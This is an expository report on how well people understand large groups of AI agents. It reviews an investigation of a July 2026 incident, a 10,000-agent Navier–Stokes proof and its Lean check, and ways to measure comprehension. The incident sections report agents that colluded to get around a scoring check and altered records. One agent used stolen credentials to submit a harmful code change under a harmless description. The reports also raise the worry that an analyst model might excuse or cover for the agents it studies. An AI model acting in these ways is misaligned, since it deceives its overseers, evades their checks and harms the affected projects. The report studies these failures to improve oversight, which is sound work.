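1. They drew a random sample of 100 messages, excluding files, from the period 7–13 July.
2. They told an analysis agent to search the transcripts for the exact action that had written each message, and to try other methods if its first search failed.
3. They counted how many messages they could trace to an agent in their collection.

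The analysis agent found the exact action for 93 of the messages. Six more probably came from agents in the collection, or from programs those agents had written, but the action itself was missing or hard to find. One message remained unexplained.

The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The transcripts recorded less of it, a little over 90% by their estimate, because some ended early or had lost a section in a reset. Both estimates are reasonable, but a sample of 100 messages leaves some uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 95% to 100% for the first (99 of 100 messages) and 86% to 97% for the second (93 of 100).

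These estimates also depend on how well the analysis agent searched. In an earlier check, the investigators tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors and found three in the 285 transcripts they had at the time. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six, so the first search had missed at least half of the messages it could have traced. OpenAI then tried to trace about 300 messages and succeeded with 25% of them, which it considered a slight underestimate.

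Even an accurate estimate of coverage gives every message equal weight. If the missing messages included one instruction that changed what hundreds of agents were doing, the investigators would have 99% of the messages and still not know why the agents changed. The sample also came only from the main board. Agents communicated elsewhere too, though the investigators think only a small minority of the relevant messages were sent there.

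To connect the transcripts, the investigators had to know when each action happened. The transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the correct time, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 at step 100 and 11:00 at step 200, for example, the method would place step 150 at 10:30. But if step 101 had taken 40 minutes and the remaining 20 minutes had been spread evenly over the other steps, step 150 would have happened at about 10:50.

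The investigators tested the method against known times and found it quite accurate in most cases. An error of 20 minutes would not affect an account of how the incident developed from day to day. But it could reverse the order of two messages, making it seem that one agent had influenced another when the second had actually influenced the first.

### Mistakes in the analysis

One mistake was failing to recognize the most important coordinator. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the messages, and the investigators first took it for a phase of a large project. They learned only on the third visit that it was a name, usually that of an agent they call PHASEONE[big]. They estimate that this agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from it, directly or through other agents.

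Someone who also mistook the agent for a phase might have read every relevant message and concluded that the group had a shared plan, without noticing that a single agent was directing much of the work.

The messages were hard for people to read. Agents wrote many of them as strings of abbreviations, and often seemed to immediately understand messages that the investigators thought contained too little context. The investigators suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Uniform behaviour can make individual agents easier to predict, but the similarity behind it may also make their messages nearly meaningless to someone who has not done their task.

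The analysis agents made mistakes of their own:

- One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- Another searched the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, although it did find real examples of conflict between agents.
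- GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, without questioning it.

In one example of the last problem, an agent used stolen login details to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it sound harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

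Either summary could have misled even a reader who checked every sentence against the transcript and found them all accurate. This kind of error is harder to find than missing data because the summary looks complete.

The three investigators tried to check the agents' analysis by hand. It was far shorter than the material it covered, but it still ran to well over 1,000 pages, which was too much for them. They ran 12 searches across the whole collection, each for a particular kind of behaviour. They did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from the searches on large joint projects, team structure and the evasion of security checks.

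Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. With the analysis agents, they understood much more about the incident than they could have by reading alone, but they were less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

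### When the analyst is also under investigation

GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used in the analysis, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model that the company had not intended to release. The investigators had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

Using Sol for the analysis carried a risk beyond ordinary mistakes. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity that it recognised as outside its task, and it might do the same to protect the agents it was studying. Reading their transcripts could make this more likely, because they contained many examples of agents helping one another. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it".

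Having a second Sol agent check the work is useful if the first one overlooked something, but less so if both tend to excuse what they read, as the two reviews of the harmful change suggest they do.

The problem affects some findings more than others. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts with a simple text search, which anyone with access to the files could repeat. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack depends on Sol's judgement of what each transcript showed. Descriptions of the agents' motives depend even more on Sol, because it chose many of the passages that the investigators read. The investigators also read some passages they had selected at random, which gave them a limited check on Sol's choices.

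A model from another company would have been a better check, but OpenAI would have had to give it access to confidential records. Investigators could also plant known events in copies of the transcripts and count how many the analyst reports. If Sol described planted cases of deception less often or more charitably than equally obvious technical events, the investigators could correct for that. This test would not catch an analyst that recognised the planted cases and reported only those honestly.

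Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the analysis agents would sabotage this investigation, but expects that to change with future models. If he is right, investigators will have less reason to trust AI analysis in the cases where they depend on it most.

### What the investigators could and could not establish

The investigators set out to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, and whether they worked together. The table lists some of their main findings alongside what remained uncertain.

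| Subject | What they established | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack | Whether a few agents were running other models |
| Motives | In their chains of thought, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but wanted to help the group | How training had produced this tendency, which was outside the scope of the investigation |
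| Coordination | A few agents assigned work to many others, who often passed parts of it on | How much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them |
| The end of the attack | Many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, including the main coordinators | Why they stopped, and whether they would have reached their goal |
| Warnings to people | Between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a person, and none did | Whether the searches missed other cases |

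Agents had also altered some of the records, apparently only in small tests, and the investigators could not rule out undetected changes.

More time or better access could have settled some of these uncertainties. For example, somebody at OpenAI may know why so many agents stopped at once. Measuring the gain from coordination is harder, because it requires comparing the group with single agents given the same total compute. Wijk and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they believe the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. This is plausible, since some experiments required one agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result.

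Access to the agents' chain of thought did allow the investigators to identify a false belief that the agents shared. The agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way, and much of their joint work was an attempt to get around this check. The investigators compared the agents' reasoning with OpenAI's account and found that OpenAI had not used such a check. They needed both sources, because knowing how the test worked would not have explained the agents' behaviour, and the transcripts alone might have led a reader to believe that the check existed.

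About a quarter of DeepMind's agents objected to the cheating, whereas more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on OpenAI's board for at least four hours when the attack began took part in it. The two groups ran on different models, but their circumstances also differed. DeepMind's agents had a channel for complaints and explicit permission to talk to one another. Many of the agents on OpenAI's board had found it because they were already looking for a way around an impossible task. Comparing the two groups cannot show which of these differences mattered.

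The investigation is also limited as a test of human understanding because there was no independent account against which to check the investigators' conclusions. OpenAI's own report drew partly on their work, so agreement between the two reports would not be strong confirmation. The investigators explained past events, but nobody asked them to predict anything.

They could have run such a test because they received the records in stages. After the second visit they had studied about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI was about to give them hundreds more. Before reading the new ones, they could have written down predictions, such as how many of the new agents had joined the attack, what reasons those agents gave and which agents assigned them work. Comparing these with the new transcripts would have shown how well an understanding based on 30% of the activity applied to the rest.

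## A proof by 10,000 agents and the effort to understand it

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents, about eight times as many as on the July message board, produced a 166-page proof. Another AI system produced a version that software could check in less than a day. Mathematicians have taken much longer to understand the argument, and people may never read most of what the agents wrote to one another.

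### What OpenAI claimed

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. With the viscosity (internal friction) set to 1, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure and *f* an outside force such as stirring. The term Δ*u* represents viscosity, which smooths out differences in speed. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. They call this a singularity, or blowup.

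In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. A proof of any one of the four statements in its official description would qualify. Under statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth, while under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, it can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says it has proved C and D and will not claim the prize.

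*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the main theorem. For any positive viscosity, some smooth force, acting only in a limited region and for a limited time, sets a resting fluid moving so that its top speed grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, while its energy stays finite.

Infinite speed is compatible with finite energy because the fast region shrinks. The solution is a vortex that becomes thinner, relatively longer and faster. In the notation of Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, its core has a radius of about λ, a length of about λ<sup>1−δ</sup> and a speed of about λ<sup>−1−δ</sup>, where δ is less than 1/200 and λ falls to zero. The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed:

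λ² × λ<sup>1−δ</sup> × λ<sup>−2−2δ</sup> = λ<sup>1−3δ</sup>.

This also falls to zero, even though the speed becomes infinite.

The result does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which Gusev and Bernal Neira say is the question most people have in mind. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed on 20 November to have proved that it can. They had not released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so nobody else could fully check their paper.

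### How the work ran

People at OpenAI chose the problem and redirected the agents several times.

| Stage | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and launched groups of agents on all the open ones | Worked on different versions of each problem, with some groups given A or B and others C or D |
| First result | Moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result | Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity |
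| Later work | Used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine the best insights from each group, and switched to a newer version of the model | Continued from the combined insights |
| 5 September | | One of the guided groups finished the proof, about 88 hours after the first launch |
| The next 17 hours | | GPT-6 Astra, a different model, wrote and checked a version in Lean |

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. While working on Navier–Stokes, they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so most of what they wrote probably never reached another agent.

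Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both OpenAI's team and Buckmaster's relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to produce a singularity by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. The force needed for each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so their results did not meet the conditions for the prize.

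### How much credit belongs to the group

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of the credit to using many agents and most of it to the strength of the model. According to Understanding AI, he had no evidence that the task needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried a smaller group because running thousands of agents is expensive.

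Brown knows the system far better than any outsider, and he gives little credit to his own field. But his figure is a judgement, and a percentage may be the wrong way to express it. Suppose that 10,000 agents using an older model would have failed, and that one agent using the new model would also have failed if given 88 hours. The result would then have required both the new model and the group.

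Measuring the gain from coordination would require a comparison with a single agent that uses the same model and total compute. If all 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent about 100 years and a group of 1,000 about 37 days. OpenAI could also run 10,000 agents that can't exchange messages to measure how much communication contributed.

A cheaper test would be to run 1,000 agents for the same 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the original computation cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, so this test might cost a tenth as much. One success or failure would be weak evidence, because another run of the same size could turn out differently. The agents would also have to start without the finished proof, which is now public.

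### What a Lean check guarantees

A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in Lean, the language that Google DeepMind's agents also used, and the software rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the earlier ones. Writing such a proof by hand is slow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise this proof, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person.

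A proof that compiles without gaps or extra assumptions is very strong evidence that the statement at the top of the file is true. People still have to check that this statement, with all its definitions, expresses the problem they meant to solve. If the Lean statement had left out the requirement that the outside force be smooth, for example, the software could have accepted a proof that did not meet the conditions for the prize.

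A reader also can't learn from a successful check why the theorem is true. Before such software existed, mathematicians usually had to follow an argument to be sure of it, so checking a proof gave them at least some understanding. With Lean, they can be nearly certain of a theorem before any person has followed its proof. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the number theorist Frank Calegari describes a proof and the understanding of it as "now clearly two quite different things".

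### Belief before understanding

The first reactions to OpenAI's proof show this separation. The Lean code compiled as expected. By 22 September, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University had told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct. But he said the paper "doesn't teach us much" and would need serious rewriting. James Maynard of the University of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

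Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not indicate which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place contributes to another. Readers can check a single step without this information, but they must check a great many before they see what the argument depends on.

Early research papers did little to help check the result either. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that the first two papers to discuss it took it as given and examined what it depends on. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* noted that nobody had published a refereed, independent verification by 12 September, four days after the announcement.

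The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules allow it to consider a solution only after the solution has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. This gives mathematicians time to study the proof, but the rules do not require anyone to show that they understand it.

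### A paper and a program that do not match

In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the Lean code with the argument in the original paper and found that they differ. This cast doubt on many readers' assumption that the code checked that argument.

They first use a school-level example to show how this can happen. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the Lean proof compiled even though the written proof was wrong. At *x* = 0, the expression equals 1, but the wrong factorisation gives −1.

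An AI system can succeed in this way whenever the Lean proof only has to compile. It may repair a mistake or replace a correct argument with another, and Lean will accept either.

The researchers then examined two passages of OpenAI's paper in detail. They asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the versions, which took about three minutes per passage, and also compared them by hand, which took much longer.

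The first passage, Lemma 8.6, concerns an equation with an input *F* and a solution. To limit the size of the solution's first *m* derivatives, the paper needs limits on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. The difference comes from how each version adds up the waves that make up the solution:

1. Each wave has a frequency *k*, which is a pair of whole numbers. If *F* has *m* + 4 limited derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as |*k*|<sup>−(*m*+4)</sup>.
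2. Solving the equation can multiply a wave by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by |*k*|<sup>*m*</sup>. The resulting terms shrink like |*k*|<sup>−3</sup>.
3. The number of frequencies of about a given size grows in proportion to |*k*|, so the total behaves like a sum of 1/|*k*|², which is finite.
4. With *m* + 5 derivatives, the terms shrink like |*k*|<sup>−4</sup>, and their total is also finite.

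Both methods give a finite total, so this mismatch is not a sign that the paper is wrong. The functions are also smooth and therefore have as many derivatives as either method needs.

The second, more substantial mismatch is in the argument that any two solutions with the same starting conditions and force must be identical. This uniqueness matters for the prize because showing that one solution blows up does not by itself rule out another that stays smooth. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean version also uses a measure of how steeply that difference varies and derives its bound by different steps, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

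The two detailed examples from Bastounis and colleagues establish that a reader cannot treat the Lean check as a check of the written argument. They do not show how much of the paper differs from the code, and the researchers do not claim that the paper contains a mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, believes that the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

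If so, the theorem is as secure as before, but people have more to understand. A mathematician who gets stuck on an unclear step in the paper may look for the details in the Lean code and find a different argument.

The paper also shows that correctly resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in all cases. A perfect automatic translator for every possible text is therefore impossible, but people can still carefully compare one paper with one program.

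### Digesting the proof

The mathematician Terence Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work that remains after someone has found a proof and checked it. Mathematicians identify the main ideas, simplify them, connect them with what they already know, and explain them so that others can use them. As AI systems find and check proofs faster, digestion becomes a larger share of the work left to do.

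Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have done some of this for OpenAI's proof. They posted the first part of a rewritten version in September and completed it in November with Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. They claim no original mathematics, and describe their aim as a readable and accessible account. In outline, the proof works as follows:

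1. It starts with a shrinking vortex whose speed becomes infinite. It satisfies the equations exactly or almost exactly in its core and far from it. In a shell around the core it does not, and keeping the fluid there moving as described would require an outside force that also becomes infinite.
2. It adds rapidly oscillating pulses of motion in this shell. These carry momentum in a way that cancels the infinite part of the force.
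3. The pulses leave smaller errors, so further rounds of corrections reduce these. After infinitely many rounds, the force that remains is smooth.

The second step is possible because the momentum a pulse carries depends on the product of two velocities, which can have a nonzero average even though the pulse pushes the fluid equally in opposite directions. Suppose the velocity away from the axis is *a* cos φ and the velocity around the axis is *b* cos φ. Each averages zero over a full cycle, but their product, *ab* cos² φ, averages *ab*/2. Pulses with the right direction and strength can therefore produce the average needed to cancel the unwanted force.

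The pulses must also remain small in extent and short-lived. Layers of the vortex move at different speeds, which first strengthens a pulse before viscosity damps it. Lei and Ren compare this with earlier methods in which mathematicians chose oscillations more freely. In this proof, the vortex limits which directions the pulses can take, so the starting vortex must have a leftover force that lies within those limits.

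This explanation tells a reader what each part is for, which Gómez-Serrano had found missing. Lei and Ren also changed OpenAI's proof. They introduced a simpler model of the vortex's core, matched the first pulses to the whole unwanted force rather than just its leading part, and recalculated the pressure once per round instead of several times. To make such changes successfully, they would need to know what each step has to achieve, so the changes are stronger evidence that they understood the proof than a statement that they found it clear.

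Unlike the Lean code, their work also checks the written argument, although other mathematicians will need to review it. Their main theorem covers the solution that blows up but not the argument that no other solution exists, where Bastounis and colleagues found the larger mismatch.

Understanding may have spread beyond these two. The mathematician Scott Armstrong reported on 26 October that specialists had broadly grasped the ideas. This was his impression of his colleagues, who could have grasped the ideas without checking every detail of the proof. Three days later, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London were still criticising AI companies for papers that few people could follow. Both accounts could be accurate if hardly anyone beyond a small number of specialists understood the ideas.

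In late September, OpenAI responded to criticism by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and explain new results. A month later, it announced a proof related to another Millennium problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, but kept the 1,147-page text private while five physicists examined it. Withholding the text may prevent confusion if the proof is faulty, but it also delays everyone else's efforts to understand it.

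### Messages that people may never read

Even a complete explanation of the proof would reveal little about how the agents found it. At ten seconds per message, reading 2.7 million messages would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. The investigators of the July incident needed AI systems to analyse about 70,000 messages and files.

The messages would also be only about a thousandth of what the agents wrote. This assumes that the average message is 40 words long, which takes ten seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and that a token is about three-quarters of a word. Reading the rest of what the agents wrote would take one person more than 3,000 years at that speed.

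Mathematicians do not need most of this to understand the proof. Human authors also leave failed attempts out of their proofs, and readers can follow the result without them. But a human author can usually explain afterwards how an idea arose. OpenAI used Codex to combine the groups' insights, so even the agents that finished the proof may have received an important idea without any record of how another group had reached it.

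Groups that worked on statements A and B presumably failed to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and mathematicians might learn why from the records of their attempts. The records could also show which idea was decisive, whether several groups found it separately, and how much the combined insights helped. These answers would be better evidence about the group's value than Brown's estimate.

The records are also relevant to a dispute over credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's tools in their own research, and Buckmaster suspects that people or agents at OpenAI knew more about their approach than the company has admitted. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It initially said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had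 found that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system. The proof cannot settle the dispute, because similar ideas could have come from the pair's work, from the earlier papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, or from the agents themselves.

An investigator could search for particular names or ideas without reading everything. But as the July investigation showed, a search can miss activity nobody thought to look for, and AI summaries can contain errors that are hard to notice. For most of the process, people may have to settle for asking a few well-chosen questions.

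### Where the difficulty comes from

The writing is probably part of the problem. Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster criticised how OpenAI wrote the paper, and Lei and Ren could explain its structure more clearly without changing the main theorem. Haste may have contributed, since OpenAI released the paper three days after the agents finished the proof. The model's training may also have contributed. In the prover-verifier experiments, rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check, but OpenAI has not said whether it trained this model in a similar way.

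The mathematics is long even when it is well written. Lei and Ren's two papers run to more than 280 pages, compared with 166 for the original, partly because they spell out calculations and explain how the pieces fit together. A reader still has to follow the vortex, the pulses and repeated rounds of corrections, all of which depend on one another. A specialist might learn the main idea in an afternoon and still need months to check the details.

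The number of agents may not have made the proof harder to understand. Readers of the paper have to follow only the argument that the 10,000 agents produced, not the agents themselves. People have also had trouble understanding AI-written proofs in two cases where news accounts mention no large group of agents. Buckmaster described the first one that Alpöge sent him, for the Euler equations, as the most horrendous proof he had ever read. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had developed with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Experts in Lean certified it the next day, but Alpöge said he did not yet fully understand it.

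A large group could still affect the result indirectly, by combining methods that no single person knows well or by leaving behind steps that different agents wrote for different purposes. Nobody has compared proofs of the same theorem by large and small groups, so these possible effects haven't been measured.

The effect of the model's strength is just as hard to isolate. A stronger model can find longer and less familiar arguments, and Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me" on parts of the Riemann proof. But a stronger model might also explain its arguments better if its developers trained it to do so. OpenAI could ask the same model to rewrite the same proof for specialists, then have one group of mathematicians study the original and another study the rewrite for equal time. If the second group could explain and adapt the argument much better, the writing was a large part of the difficulty.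 If both groups did equally badly, the mathematics would be the more likely cause, though the model might also be poor at explaining it.

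## Measuring capability and comprehension separately

Mathematicians have struggled with a 166-page proof and developers with failed runs of five agents, but nobody can say whose difficulty was greater. To find out whether understanding keeps up with capability, researchers need to score both on the same systems. They also need to keep a system's success rate from affecting the comprehension score for reasons unrelated to what people understand.

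### Real tasks, simplified tasks and automatic scores

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided tests of explanations into three kinds:

- application-grounded tests, in which experts do a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the help of an explanation
- human-grounded tests, in which people who may not be experts do a simplified version of a task
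- functionally-grounded tests, in which nobody takes part and a formula stands in for the quality of the explanation

The DiLLS study, in which developers diagnosed failed runs, is close to an application-grounded test. Scores on Who&When are functionally grounded, because nobody has to use the programs' diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered formulas most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them.

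Researchers have often not tested explanations with users, according to Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three machine-learning conferences. By this classification, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model does, but only 11% included a study with users. These figures are rough, since the researchers checked just 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

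Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has treated the three kinds of test as separate specialities and produced precise scores that have not been proven useful. They want researchers to treat each automatic score as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts how well people do a particular task. Without this check, the choice of score can be arbitrary. *DECODE* (2026) points out that different scores can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

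Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone act. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports that at least one reviewer found the work insufficiently actionable in 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on this subject. It also notes that many studies of language models' internal mechanisms examine the prediction of a single token, which is far smaller in scale than a run with thousands of messages.

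### Four measures of comprehension

Two of Doshi-Velez and Kim's simplified tasks suit groups of agents well. In forward simulation, a person predicts what the system will do, whether or not that is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change for the system to produce a different result, which is close to proposing a repair. The table adds two more tasks, locating a cause and explaining it to someone else, and uses the planner's system as an example.

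| Measure | Possible test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | Which town will the system name if Corley's official table also fails to load? | Whether the person knows the reason or has only noticed a habit |
| Locating a cause | Which step led to the wrong answer? | Whether the person knows what was wrong with that step |
| Repairing a fault | Change one instruction so that the system names Arden | Whether the repair worked by luck, or failed because the agents could not carry out a sensible instruction |
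| Explaining to a third person | Tell a colleague what happened, then give the colleague the prediction test | How much the result depends on the person's skill at explaining and the colleague's existing knowledge |

Prediction is the easiest to score, because researchers can run the system and compare its behavior with the prediction. But a person who knows the right answer to a question can predict that a good system will give it, without knowing anything about the system. Prediction tests therefore need cases where the system goes wrong or could reasonably do several things.

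Scores for locating the cause of a failure depend on whether the failure labels are valid. A repair should also work on new tasks. If a developer bans newspapers as a source, the system will get Belford right but fail on questions whose answers appear only in newspapers.

Testing whether a colleague can use an explanation to predict what the system will do makes it harder for a fluent but wrong explanation to score well. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using human-written explanations as a baseline, which also works here. If an engineer who has studied a run for a week cannot prepare a colleague to make these predictions, a summarising tool's poor score is weak evidence that the tool is at fault.

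None of the four measures relies on people's ratings of their own understanding, because confidence can rise much more than accuracy. In the user study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without the model's explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

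### When success makes prediction easier

Suppose a single agent and a group of agents attempt the same tasks, and observers read the first half of each run and predict whether the system will succeed.

| | Single agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| System succeeds | 40% | 80% |
| Observers predict the outcome correctly | 72% | 84% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome | 60% | 80% |
| Share of the remaining error removed | 0.30 | 0.20 |

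The observers appear to understand the group better, because their accuracy is 12 percentage points higher. But someone who had never seen a transcript could get 80% by always predicting that the group would succeed. If *a* is the observers' accuracy and *b* is the accuracy of this simple guess, the baseline-corrected score is

*C* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

For the single agent, *C* = (0.72 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.30. Guessing produces 40 errors in 100 runs and the observers make 28, so reading the transcripts removes 12 of the 40 errors. For the group, *C* = (0.84 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.20, because reading removes only 4 of 20 errors. The observers' accuracy is therefore higher for the group than for the single agent, but their comprehension is lower.

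The corrected score becomes unstable when a system almost always succeeds. At a success rate of 98%, always predicting success leaves two errors in 100 runs, and one more correct prediction raises *C* by 0.5. Even in the example above, observers would need to make about 1,850 independent predictions for each system before the difference of 0.10 was twice its standard error.

A more efficient test would use equal numbers of successful and failed runs, and tell the observers so. Guessing would then be right half the time for both systems, and about 750 predictions per system would be enough. Researchers should also report accuracy separately for successes and failures. The observers could reach 84% accuracy on the group by recognising 95% of its successes but only 40% of its failures, which they most need to recognise.

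The choice of correction can decide the result in real studies too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier comparison of two image-recognition models. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated one part of a model, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32.

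Colin and colleagues repeated the test with the strongly activating images replaced by ones that carried almost no information. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably by working out what each part did not respond to. Scores with the original images were 23.0 points above this baseline for ResNet-50 and 26.4 points above it for ViT-B/32, but the share of the remaining error removed was nearly the same, at 0.575 and 0.569. Because the comparison depends on the correction used, researchers should choose it before they see the data.

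In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues measured capability and human interpretability separately for six vision models. They analysed responses from 377 participants, who either clicked where they expected one of a model's features to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The four newer, general-purpose models scored lower than an older model of similar size on both tasks. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately and described least consistently.

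The paper concludes that capability and interpretability are unrelated, since none of the correlations between them was significant. But with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. All six correlations between interpretability and performance on image classification and segmentation were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77, while those with a third benchmark were close to zero. The data fit either no relationship or a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to be harder to interpret. The study also covers only features inside single models, so it doesn't show how well people would follow a group of agents.

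### Task difficulty, compute, AI help and correctness

Developers tend to give harder tasks to stronger systems. If people can explain fewer of the failures of a large group of agents, its tasks may simply be hard to follow, whichever system does them. Giving every system the same tasks solves only part of this problem. If a weak system fails on 60 of 100 tasks and a strong one on 20, the strong system's failures will mostly come from the hardest tasks. Researchers can limit the comparison to tasks that both systems failed, or plant the same fault in both.

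Comprehension tests also need matched compute budgets, because a group with a larger budget may leave more text to read. The readers' time has to be equal as well.

When people use an AI assistant during a test of their understanding, their scores may partly reflect the assistant's ability. For example, an engineer might predict 80% of a system's actions correctly with an AI analyst and 55% after the analyst is switched off, while the analyst alone predicts 78%. The 80% score is useful to a company that will always have the analyst, but it overstates how well the engineer understands the system alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studies people who consult an assistant about the board game Othello and uses their performance without the assistant as its outcome. A study of agents could report scores for the person with the assistant, the assistant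 alone, and the person after the assistant is removed.

Checks of correctness can also improve without anyone understanding more. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether small models could detect deception by larger agents. When language models judged the agents' work directly, their accuracy fell substantially as the agents grew larger. The paper's method uses a language model only to extract individual facts, which a logic program then combines into a verdict. Its accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size tested, even when the judge was about a tenth as large as the agent, but the verdict alone does not explain the deception.

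### Messages that affect nobody

Agents do not always act on the messages they receive, though a person reading the messages may assume they do. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) describe such a case in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They trained pairs of small neural networks to play a game. In each round, both agents saw a new table of rewards, sent each other a symbol, and then chose an action at the same time. Each agent's reward depended on both actions.

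One agent seemed to learn to announce what it was about to do. Lowe and colleagues measured this as the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *p*(*a*, *m*) log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))].

The result is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. The table shows the values for the smallest version of the game, where each agent has two actions.

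| Training | Information in the message about the sender's action |
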